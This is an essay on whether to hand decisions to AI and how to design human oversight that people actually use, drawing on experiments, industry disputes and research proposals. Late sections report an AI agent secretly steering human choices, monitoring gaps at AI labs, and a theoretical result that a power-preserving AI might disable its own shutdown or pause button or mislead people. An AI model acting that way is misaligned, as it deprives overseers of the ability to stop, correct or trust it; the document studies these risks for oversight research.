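### Decisions that cost lives

The argument for handing decisions to an AI is most persuasive where a worse decision kills someone. Suppose an AI decides which emergency patients need surgery at once. Out of every 1,000 patients, it misjudges 10 and a doctor misjudges 50, with no overlap between the two groups. If the doctor overrules the AI whenever they disagree, she corrects its 10 mistakes but adds 50 of her own. Her veto harms 40 more patients than it helps, and it is hard to tell the families of those harmed that human control was worth it.

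Supporters of the argument usually give the example of self-driving cars, according to *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or stop altogether. By the same reasoning, refusing to let AI prevent disasters that people can't would be irrational or even unethical.

Both examples support delegating a task. They give the doctor a good reason not to overrule the AI on individual patients, but they give the hospital no reason to give up its right to withdraw the AI if more patients start dying. People also agree on how to measure success in both examples, because almost everyone wants fewer deaths. There is no similar measure of whether an AI has chosen the right balance between prosperity and privacy.

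A handoverist can reply that using the right to withdraw badly also kills people. If human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill 10,000, then a government that banned the AI after one horrifying crash would cause 30,000 extra deaths each year of the ban. Some opponents of handover openly accept a tradeoff of this sort. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, lists among his team's principles that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this sometimes reduces security and economic growth. His post on the company's blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), says it gives only his own views.

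### Self-determination and mistakes

Teslo objects to handing control to AI even if people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to the handover. On this view, governing themselves is part of what people want, so a good ruler could give them everything they would have voted for and still leave that want unmet. Similarly, an adult can resent her parents for choosing where she lives, even if they choose well.

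If people value self-government, they might also be free to vote it away, but a permanent handover to an AI is harder to justify by consent. The losers of an ordinary election accept the result partly because they can try to win the next one. If 60% of voters chose a permanent handover, the other 40% would never get another chance, and neither would anybody born later. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A revocable delegation avoids this problem because the next generation can cancel it.

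The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) argues in *All Watched Over* that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. He therefore doesn't want anyone to have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a company or a well-behaved AI. He thinks a model's personality, however good, can't replace a democratic process.

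Barak answers two common arguments for central control. The first is that markets will force people to cede control. He replies that an economy is ultimately about what humans value. This is his weaker reply, because companies might compete for the spending of other companies' AIs. The second argument is that only a safety-minded laboratory, a government or an aligned AI can be trusted with such power. He replies that governments have long cited threats to justify taking away people's freedoms. Some of the threats were real, such as Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, but in hindsight the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. The comparison is a good reason to demand evidence of a threat, but it is less useful for judging how much freedom people should keep if AI could kill everyone, because spies never posed so large a danger.

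Handoverists and their critics can agree that a truly benevolent AI would govern well and still disagree about whether anyone could tell that an AI was benevolent. Teslo doubts that anyone could. If people wrongly judge an AI to be benevolent and have stopped steering, they have no way to correct the mistake.

A rough calculation shows what the power to remove an AI might be worth. Suppose a future run by people has a value of 100, and there is a 5% chance that an AI which seems benevolent isn't. If it isn't, people who can't remove it end up with 0, and people who remove it in time end up with 90. The power to remove it is then worth 5% of 90, or 4.5. That justifies accepting delays and misguided interventions that reduce the future's value by up to about 4.7 in the 95% of cases where the AI is good. If people would notice the problem and succeed in removing the AI only half the time, the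 acceptable loss falls to 2.4. If they have lost all interest in what the AI does, the power is worth nothing.

A good reply to this argument is that it seems not to matter whether people formally keep the right to remove a superintelligence, because a hostile one would not let anyone remove it and a benevolent one would step down if people asked. But there are cases in between, such as an AI that means well and is mistaken about what people want, or one whose values drift slowly over decades. People may also change their minds about what a good life is. In all of these cases, the AI's willingness to step down would be useful only if somebody was still paying enough attention to ask.

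### What Axios reported about Anthropic

The dispute reached a wider public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's article. Citing unnamed sources, the article reported that the company's staff commonly think people ought to let a superintelligent AI make some decisions in their place. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to believe that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. The headline used the phrase "surrendering human free will", but the article attributed that fear to critics, who called the view a slippery slope.

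Mills also listed remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans, and he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills added that Amodei had also spoken of many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

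Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in CP24's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026), he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify the loss of self-government.

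Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called the first "a terrible idea" and had a "mixed" view of the second, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He thought some automation might need to slow or stop, either because people need time to adapt to job losses or because AI was building its successors with too little supervision. CP24 notes that he didn't say where the limit on AI self-improvement should be or address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

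Amodei's rivals made statements close to his own. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer but losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch" and, like Amodei, called handover a "terrible idea". Neither Altman nor Wang named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

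Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the reply consistent with Amodei's public record and thought Axios's framing uncharitable, because anyone who uses a coding agent has already given an AI some power to decide. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams may have in mind the co-founder Tom Brown, who, according to Parekh, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But Brown could expect a handoff without favouring one, and colleagues' statements are better evidence about Anthropic than about Amodei's own beliefs.

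Most of the remarks Mills quoted concern tasks or powers that people could take back. A university can dismiss the head of a laboratory, human or not, and a hospital can stop using an AI. The imagined economy comes closest to handover, because people who depended on AIs for their income would be in a weak position to overrule them. Barak singles out the same passage, saying it makes AIs into parents who reward and punish their human children, though he acknowledges that Amodei was very uncertain about it. So Amodei may sincerely oppose government by AI and still favour delegating so much to AIs that people would find it hard to reverse.

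### When people think steering is futile

Many people who expect a handover to AI do not want it. Ball calls their view the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard in October, he said that people in the industry accept a future run by AI because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", rather than because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that he despises this consensus. Ball published an adapted version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website in November.

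Teslo met someone at one of the big AI companies who fits the description. He told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by AI, but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and that he was more afraid of everybody dying. He still had a wish about how the future should go, but he seemed to lack the motivation to steer, since people rarely spend effort on a result they think they can't change.

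Such a belief can help make itself true. Imagine that 100 senior researchers all dislike their company's plan to let an AI develop its successor unsupervised. The company would drop the plan if at least 40 of them refused to work on it, but a smaller group would lose their jobs without stopping it. Each researcher will therefore refuse only if she expects at least 39 others to do so. If they all expect about 10 refusals, nobody refuses and the plan goes ahead, which seems to confirm that resistance was hopeless. If they dislike the plan just as much but all expect 60 refusals, all 100 refuse and the company drops the plan.

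Over a longer period, the belief can also change what people are able to do. A finance ministry that expects AI to take over economic policy may stop training economists. Twenty years later, it will be unable to check the AI's proposals, and its officials will be right to say they have no choice.

Sometimes, though, steering is futile whatever people believe. If a rival company would carry out the same plan six months later, even 100 refusals would only delay it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations have prospered by embracing AI and end up handing more of themselves over to it. Ball similarly concedes that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

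Even then, a government that can bind all the companies, or several governments acting together, may be able to do what one company can't. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo says some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. This is only an anecdote, but it fits people caught in a situation like the researchers' better than it fits people who have stopped caring.

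It is hard to tell from events which case applies, because when nobody resists a plan, we can't see what resistance would have achieved. Ball points out that if people who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago had been told what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is evidence against their forecasts of how fast AI would change things, but weaker evidence about where things will end. Jobs could last until AI passes some threshold and then disappear quickly, and people can keep their jobs while approving whatever an AI proposes.

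Someone who is fairly sure that steering is futile may still have reason to try. Even if she thinks there is a 90% chance that handover will happen whatever she does, the other 10% can justify a lot of effort when so much is at stake. She can also try to influence which AI receives the power and on what terms. Bentham's Bulldog, who wants a handover, worries mainly about getting the wrong kind. Saying that handover is inevitable can also provoke resistance. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear such talk is feeding a public backlash, and that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, has cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots.

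### Do the opponents have an alternative?

Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but he thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligent AI. He sums up the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". In his view, most of their leaders know that handover is unwanted, have no better solution, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that people and wiser AIs will work something out later.

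In a separate post, which Mowshowitz discusses, Barak suggests using monitoring and aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would work only if the aligned AIs stayed ahead, and Barak himself thinks people will lose control on the present path. Mowshowitz calls the post excellent of its type but says the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

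The charge is fair against companies that promise permanent human control while racing to build systems they may be unable to control. It does less damage to the case against handover, because handover is not obviously stable either. Handover depends on judging whether an AI is benevolent, which nobody yet knows how to do, and a wrong judgement could not be corrected. The one alternative Mowshowitz exempts, not building superintelligence, would need governments to hold back every company at once, which is roughly what Teslo's insiders say they are waiting for.

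An arrangement can also be worth having even if it won't last. Suppose people delegated widely to AI and could take back authority only for the first thirty years, after which competition would have worn away that power. They could use that time to learn how to test whether an AI is benevolent before deciding whether to hand over authority for good, a decision they could not reverse.

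## How can oversight be arranged so that people use their power?

People gain little from keeping authority over an AI if they approve whatever it proposes. An employer can't order an overseer to care, but it decides how many options she has, what her job consists of, when she sees the AI's answer and whether anyone tests her. Experiments support some of these arrangements, while the case for others is mostly argument. All of them take time, and some can make decisions worse.

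### Leaving a real choice

The drone experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) measured how responsible overseers feel and also asked them about the work itself. The paper reports that when the AI left people only one action, which was nearly always the right one, they decided faster and saved more drones than people who had two, four or six.

They also felt less autonomous and tended to find the work less meaningful, and the difference grew. After the first flight, they rated the meaning of their work at most 0.3 points below the other groups on a seven-point scale. After the ninth, the gap was 0.5 to 0.7 points, although they had spent only about ten minutes using the system.

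The number of options had no clear effect on motivation, but the experiment measured motivation by asking whether people had fun, which is different from wanting to steer. Faas and colleagues expect motivation to decline over months, because research on other jobs finds that people who see little meaning in their work become less motivated. Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with a rate of correct decisions about five percentage points higher. However, saving drones may have made people feel more autonomous, rather than autonomy helping them save drones.

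In a case study by Strich and colleagues, which the drone paper cites, loan officers had to enter customers' details into an AI system and pass on its decision. Some began to manipulate the details to influence the result. They still wanted to steer, but now they did it where nobody could check their judgement.

An overseer needs more than one option to correct an imperfect AI, but if the AI were perfect, extra options would only give her more chances to make a mistake. A designer could have the AI grey out actions it classifies as unsafe, let the overseer restore them, and count how often she was right to do so. This would also show whether her remaining choices were real or only pseudo-options.

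### Work that an overseer can do well

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking the answers again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't do this for every test, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant, who set out to find students whom the AI had wrongly failed, had a better experience than the rest.

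The participants then designed their own interfaces. They wanted to know exactly what their job was and where the AI was weak, to contribute something that mattered, and to talk to other overseers. Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because the buttons tempted people to mark everything again. Other groups set borderline cases apart.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues connect these wishes to research on job design, according to which people do better work when they understand their role and can see the effect of what they do. For example, an interface could show immediately how a correction to the marking scheme changes the whole class's grades. An admissions officer might be responsible for making sure that the tool rejects nobody because of a misread transcript, and see how many applicants she has saved from this. She would then have a skill to improve and a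 visible result, which she would lack if she were only told to check a thousand files.

The workshops show what a dozen overseers wanted, but not whether it would help them catch more errors. Some of the ideas could backfire. Without an accept button, the record wouldn't show whether the overseer checked a mark or never opened it. Several participants wanted to start with the cases in which the AI was least confident, but this would steer them away from its confident mistakes. Adding a random sample of confident cases would partly solve the problem.

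### Answering before the AI does

An interface can also have the overseer give her own judgement before it shows her the AI's. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, and Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such methods can reduce over-reliance on AI. This is probably because an overseer who sees the tool's answer first may never form a view that could conflict with it. If she has already written "admit" and the tool's answer is "reject", she has to explain the difference to herself.

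The obvious drawback is that she does all the work she would have done without the AI, which at ten minutes a file is 167 hours for a thousand files. But the university could hide the tool's answer on just 50 files chosen at random, which would take her just over eight hours. Her 50 independent answers would show how often she and the tool really disagree. She could tell from a sudden rise in disagreement that the tool had changed, even if she had stopped reading the other files closely.

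These 50 files also give her regular practice without the AI. The case for practice is indirect, since it rests on the colonoscopy studies, which disagree about whether experienced doctors lose skill and don't show how much practice would be enough. If the AI is good, practising without it on real cases can also hurt people. If the AI caused the improvement among the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, about eight in every hundred patients treated without it for practice would go home with a growth that it would have helped to find. An overseer who judges each case before seeing the AI's answer gets most of the practice, and the applicant or patient still benefits from the AI.

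### Planted errors

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites visual search experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30 to 40% when they were rare. Neither slowing people down nor adding a second searcher reliably helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experiments in which the only remedy that increased detection was to show people bursts of frequent targets and then tell them whether they had been right. This also raised the number of false alarms.

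Airports use a version of this remedy. Their X-ray machines sometimes project a picture of a gun or bomb into a passenger's bag, and the machine tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fictitious. This is called threat image projection. It makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback that they would otherwise almost never receive, and measures how many threats they catch. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

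An organisation can give the people who review an AI's recommendations a reason to stay alert by mixing in some that it knows are wrong. Deliberately making the AI less reliable would give them the same reason, but could let bad recommendations through. The organisation has to intercept the planted recommendations before they take effect, so that no applicant receives a rejection that was only a test.

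The best recent evidence that planting targets helps people find real ones comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which students searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked sooner at shapes resembling the targets that the researchers planted most often, but did not examine more of the screen. In another experiment, planting only one of two kinds of target did not help people find the other kind.

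This is a serious limit for oversight, because the errors that matter most may be ones that nobody has thought of planting. If a university plants only misread transcripts, for example, its admissions officer may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that the tool penalises applicants who took a year out to care for a parent.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) found less benefit from planted targets in a laboratory imitation of breast screening. They compared the usual two readers per image with a single reader who also saw many planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, the planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, so people were readier to report a target but not clearly better at recognising one. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Still, one reader with planted targets did about as well as two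 without, for the same amount of work, so planting could suit organisations with few qualified reviewers.

Airport screening shows how planting errors can go wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% to look artificial or to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions a miss rate as high as 95% in undercover tests at American airports. The two figures come from different airports and very different tests, but they suggest that a good score on planted errors may not carry over to real ones.

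Organisations also have to use the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that airports had sent incomplete data on planted threats every year from 2009 to 2014. After analysing several months of better data, the agency in charge decided in 2017 that the system of planted threats kept screeners vigilant but was of little use for designing their training.

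### Auditing a reviewer

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The reviewer reverses 20, of which 10 were wrong and 10 were right, so she has caught 20% of the errors. If each needless reversal creates a new error, the university still ends up with 50 errors, as many as it would have had without her.

Her override rate, the share of recommendations she reverses, is 2%. We can learn very little from that number alone, because three quite different reviewers could have the same rate.

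| Reversals that were needed, out of 20 | Faults caught, out of 50 | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | 20% | 50 |
| 0 | 0% | 70 |

A low override rate is just as ambiguous, as the four overseers who never intervened show. If a manager sets a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by reversing recommendations at random.

In practice, nobody would know that exactly 50 recommendations were wrong, so the university estimates the reviewer's detection rate by planting 40 known faults, which add 4% to her workload. She catches 8, which gives an estimate of 20%, but with so few planted faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 250 planted faults.

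The university can learn more by having somebody carefully re-examine the 20 real recommendations she reversed, which shows that 10 of them were wrong. If she caught a fifth of the real faults, there were about 50, and she missed about 40. If she caught between 10% and 35%, there were between 29 and 100 in total, and chance variation in the number she caught would widen that range. These estimates assume that the planted faults were as hard to spot as the real ones. If they were easier, more errors are getting through than the audit suggests.

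The same re-examination can reduce the harm from needless reversals. If a second reader checks every reversal and decides each one correctly, the reviewer's 10 corrections stand and her 10 mistakes are undone, leaving 40 errors instead of 50. The second reader needs to check only 20 files.

### Permissions that run out

Most permissions last until somebody withdraws them. If a university lets an AI tool reject the weakest applicants without review, an indifferent overseer will leave that power in place indefinitely. But if the permission expires each June, people will go back to making those decisions unless someone asks to renew it, and the university can require that person to give reasons.

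When a power is due to expire, people can renew it without reconsidering whether it should exist. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act that were due to expire. Renewing an AI's authority will be even easier if everyone who could do its work has left, because letting that authority lapse would then be a disaster.

Expiry is therefore likely to work better when renewal depends on evidence. The university could adapt the rule for airport screeners and renew the tool's permission only if its reviewers had caught a set share of planted faults and staff had recently processed a batch of applications without the tool. Processing that batch would give staff practice and show that the university could still refuse to renew.

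How often an AI's permission should need renewal depends on how quickly people lose the ability to take over. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the decline appeared within three months of the AI's arrival, so if loss of skill caused it, a five-year permission would be far too long. Frequent renewals take more work, though, and people may start signing them routinely. Some systems also can't safely stop on a fixed date. If a committee forgets to meet, an AI that runs a hospital's emergency dispatch should fall back to narrower powers instead of switching off.

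### What AI companies could report

Companies that develop AI increasingly use it to do their own research, and an error in that work could affect every later system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls for a common standard for reporting how extensively companies use AI in this way. "Handoff" here means delegating AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies, which is much narrower than giving AI lasting authority over society.

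Work involving AI agents can be divided into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Agents already do most of the work and most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still make the major decisions, but agents "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result.

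An average like 26% could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that they lead every task in a quarter of the projects and none elsewhere. In the second case, AI systems would already be running some lines of research from beginning to end. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to rate each type of task on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

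One developer has already published something similar. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine of the model's main contributors rated how far AI had automated 11 types of task, on a five-level scale. Experiments and deployment reached level 4, at which AI works independently towards goals that people set. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never rose above 3. These are a team's opinions of its own work, but they show that such reporting is feasible and that automation can be uneven across tasks.

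Automation levels describe who does the work, not whether anyone could stop it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Several of Apollo's other proposals try to measure that gap directly. Companies would:

- plant flaws, such as a hidden weakness in some code, and report the share that gets past both AI monitors and people;
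- report how long people take to review a flagged problem and fix it;
- list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents;
- report how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals for those decisions;
- describe every case in which an agent made such a decision anyway.

Delays can be long even when monitors work. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If people review 50 transcripts a week, a sudden batch of 5,000 flagged transcripts would take them nearly two years. A company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough.

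The most direct way to address rubber-stamping is to plant flawed decisions and see whether people reject them. When an AI agent secretly promoted an option in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose it 86% of the time. But major decisions are rare, and few people make them. If a company planted ten bad proposals a year and its executives rejected two, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Executives might also learn to recognise the tests. The method seems better suited to reviewers who handle hundreds of cases. For the largest decisions, outsiders may learn more by reading the reasons that executives gave at the time.

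Pistillo and colleagues want independent examiners to check the reports because companies now choose what to disclose and how to measure it. Apollo tests companies' monitoring systems and might gain work from such a rule, but that doesn't weaken the argument for outside checks.

### When people make results worse

All these measures try to get people more involved, and sometimes that makes decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations did better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when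 the AI was stronger.

Those experiments mostly predate today's systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the problem was disappearing. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger successor, suggests that it persists. It finds that people with AI do better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person and the AI does better alone. That would put a typical combination at about the 36th percentile of the stronger party's results. The 2024 and 2026 estimates overlap, so it isn't clear that the loss has grown.

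The comparison is somewhat biased against human-AI combinations, because it picks the better of human and AI after seeing how both performed, whereas an organisation has to choose beforehand. The results also vary enormously between studies. But as AI improves, it will more often outperform people, and adding a person tends to lower performance in those cases. Anyone who proposes human review of an accurate system should expect to lose some accuracy and be able to explain what benefit justifies the loss.

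They mainly get protection against failures that the average doesn't capture. An experiment with a fixed AI and a few hundred routine cases can't show the value of noticing that the AI has changed, or of refusing something irreversible. In such cases, wrongly approving something can also do far more harm than wrongly blocking it. A company that needlessly delays a training run loses some weeks, but one that wrongly approves a run may create a system it can't control. The reviewer in the audit was useless when a missed fault and a needless veto did equal harm. If a missed fault did ten times as much harm, she would prevent ten units of harm for every one she caused.

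It makes sense to concentrate people's effort on relatively few decisions. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes a system for automating scientific research, argues that people contribute most at a few points, such as choosing a hypothesis or reviewing the design of an experiment. Approving every step would use up the time that automation saves. The argument is about the quality of research, but it also applies to control, though the points would be different.

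Human judgement is worth the time and effort when a decision is hard to reverse, when it settles what the AI should aim for, or when it changes people's power to oversee the AI. If people let agents switch off their own monitoring, for example, no amount of care over other decisions will make up for it. Routine decisions with quick, measurable results need much less attention, and reviewing a sample of them is usually enough.

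The admissions officer had 167 hours for 1,000 files. She could instead spend half an hour on each of 200 borderline applications and 40 planted faults hidden among them. She could then spend ten minutes on each of 50 randomly chosen files without seeing the tool's answer. That would leave her nearly a working week to argue about what kind of class the university should admit.

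## Can an AI be built to preserve its users' ability and wish to decide?

An employer can plant errors or hide an AI tool's answer to keep the people overseeing it thinking. Nobody does this for a man who asks a chatbot whether he should leave his wife, so any protection for his ability to decide will have to come from how the chatbot behaves.

Developers usually try to make an AI do what its users intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI could do this perfectly and still leave people less able to form and pursue their own goals.

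### Help that narrows later choices

Mitelut and colleagues call an AI intent-aligned if it chooses whatever it expects a person to approve of. They object that people's intentions aren't fixed. An AI's advice affects what people want next, and people with few, predictable wants are easier to satisfy. Such an AI could therefore narrow people's goals without lying, seeking power or misunderstanding anyone.

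Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a person chooses among four options 10,000 times. The options are equally rewarding in the long run, and the value the person places on each drifts at random. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation makes that option slightly more attractive. This effect is only 1/200 as strong as the random drift, yet the person increasingly chooses one option and drops the rest.

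A rough calculation shows how such a small nudge can matter. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically move a value by the equivalent of about 100 pushes in one direction. Nudges in a single direction don't cancel, and 10,000 of them add up to 50 pushes. An option that gets ahead is also the one nudged next, so its lead tends to grow.

But this works only if the nudges last. If all influences faded by 1% each round, the nudges would add up to at most half a push, while the random pushes would typically keep the value about seven pushes from its starting point. In the persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. The simulation also leaves out boredom, friends and rival advisers, all of which can widen people's choices again.

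The simulated person may not have lost the ability to choose, since the other three options still exist and still give rewards. The person is no longer inclined to take them, so the simulation models the loss of the wish to decide better than the loss of the ability.

Defenders of intent alignment can reply that people intend to keep their freedom, so an AI that understood them would protect it. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply, but think that an AI needs a separate objective for preserving agency, because people don't reliably notice when they are losing it. A student who asks a chatbot for one essay after another could lose the ability to write without ever intending to, even though no single request conflicts with her intentions.

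Their proposed objective adds up the value of the goals still within people's reach and penalises any action that makes one of them less attainable, so a large gain in one goal can't easily hide the loss of another. However, they count only goals that promote well-being, and they expect AI systems to do more and more of the evaluating. This would give the AI some of the judgements the proposal is meant to protect. As a practical shortcut, they suggest checking the AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people wrote.

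### Counting what a person could bring about

A measure called empowerment avoids judging which goals are good. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use a version of it to train an assistant. The original measure is

*C* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is the person's next *n* actions and *S*′ is the state of the world afterwards. The mutual information *I* is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is taken over all the ways she might choose her actions.

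If every outcome reliably follows from some action, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes they can reach. An admissions officer who can enact any of eight policies has 3 bits. If her AI assistant closes off all but two, she has 1 bit, even if those are the two best policies. Eight placebo buttons would give her 0 bits because they all lead to the same outcome.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure power by goals instead. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates her chance of reaching it if she tried, so it doesn't have to work out which goal she actually has. It raises each chance to an exponent (they favour 2), adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Eight goals she can reach for certain again give 3 bits. Four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, because 4 × 0.25 = 1, while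 two certain goals give 1 bit.

The objective then combines everyone's power, giving the most weight to those who have the least. With one natural setting, if two people each have a choice between two options, nothing the AI gives one of them can make up for taking away the other's choice. An AI with this objective would have little reason to help a small elite take power from everyone else.

### Training assistants on these measures

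Ellis and colleagues built a coding assistant that completes predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. They took attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated how predictable the rest was. They trained the assistant to supply the longest stretch that stayed above a set level of predictability, and then stop. The method needs no ratings from users.

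Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the new one. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). They also deleted less of what they had accepted.

This is good evidence that an assistant can do less and please people more, but weaker evidence about control. The new assistant's suggestions were about half as long, which may be the main reason people liked it. Nobody measured whether people made more of the important decisions or understood their programs better.

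A predictable choice can still be important. An assistant that drafted admissions policies this way might fill in the usual rule about grades, because most universities have one, but stop to ask about the wording of the welcome letter. The officer would be asked to decide only the things that vary between universities. She would have to notice the common rules herself if she wanted to question them.

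*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a test of an earlier version of their measure in a small simulated world. A locked door separated a simulated person from most of the grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and its reward depended only on how many places the person could reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

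For more complicated situations, the results are mathematical rather than experimental, and some are encouraging. The AI would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but it would not keep asking. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and waiting is only a minor inconvenience, asking once raises her effective chance of getting what she wanted from 89% to 96%, and asking again would lower it slightly. The AI would also keep menus short, because people make more mistakes with long ones.

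Heitzig and Potham's analysis also has less welcome results. The AI usually disables a button that would destroy it, since people would permanently lose its help. It normally leaves a pause button working, but may disable that too if people would press it often or if they depend heavily on the AI. So a very useful AI, trained to preserve human power, might take away people's power to stop it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are undesirable, because the AI would do these things only when doing so raises total human power. But that isn't very reassuring if their measure of power leaves out something important.

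The objective doesn't give the AI a reason to reduce people's dependence on it either. The paper suggests making the AI plan as if it might at any time start acting randomly or even against human power. It would then have a reason to make sure people could manage without it.

### Why the wish to decide is harder to reward

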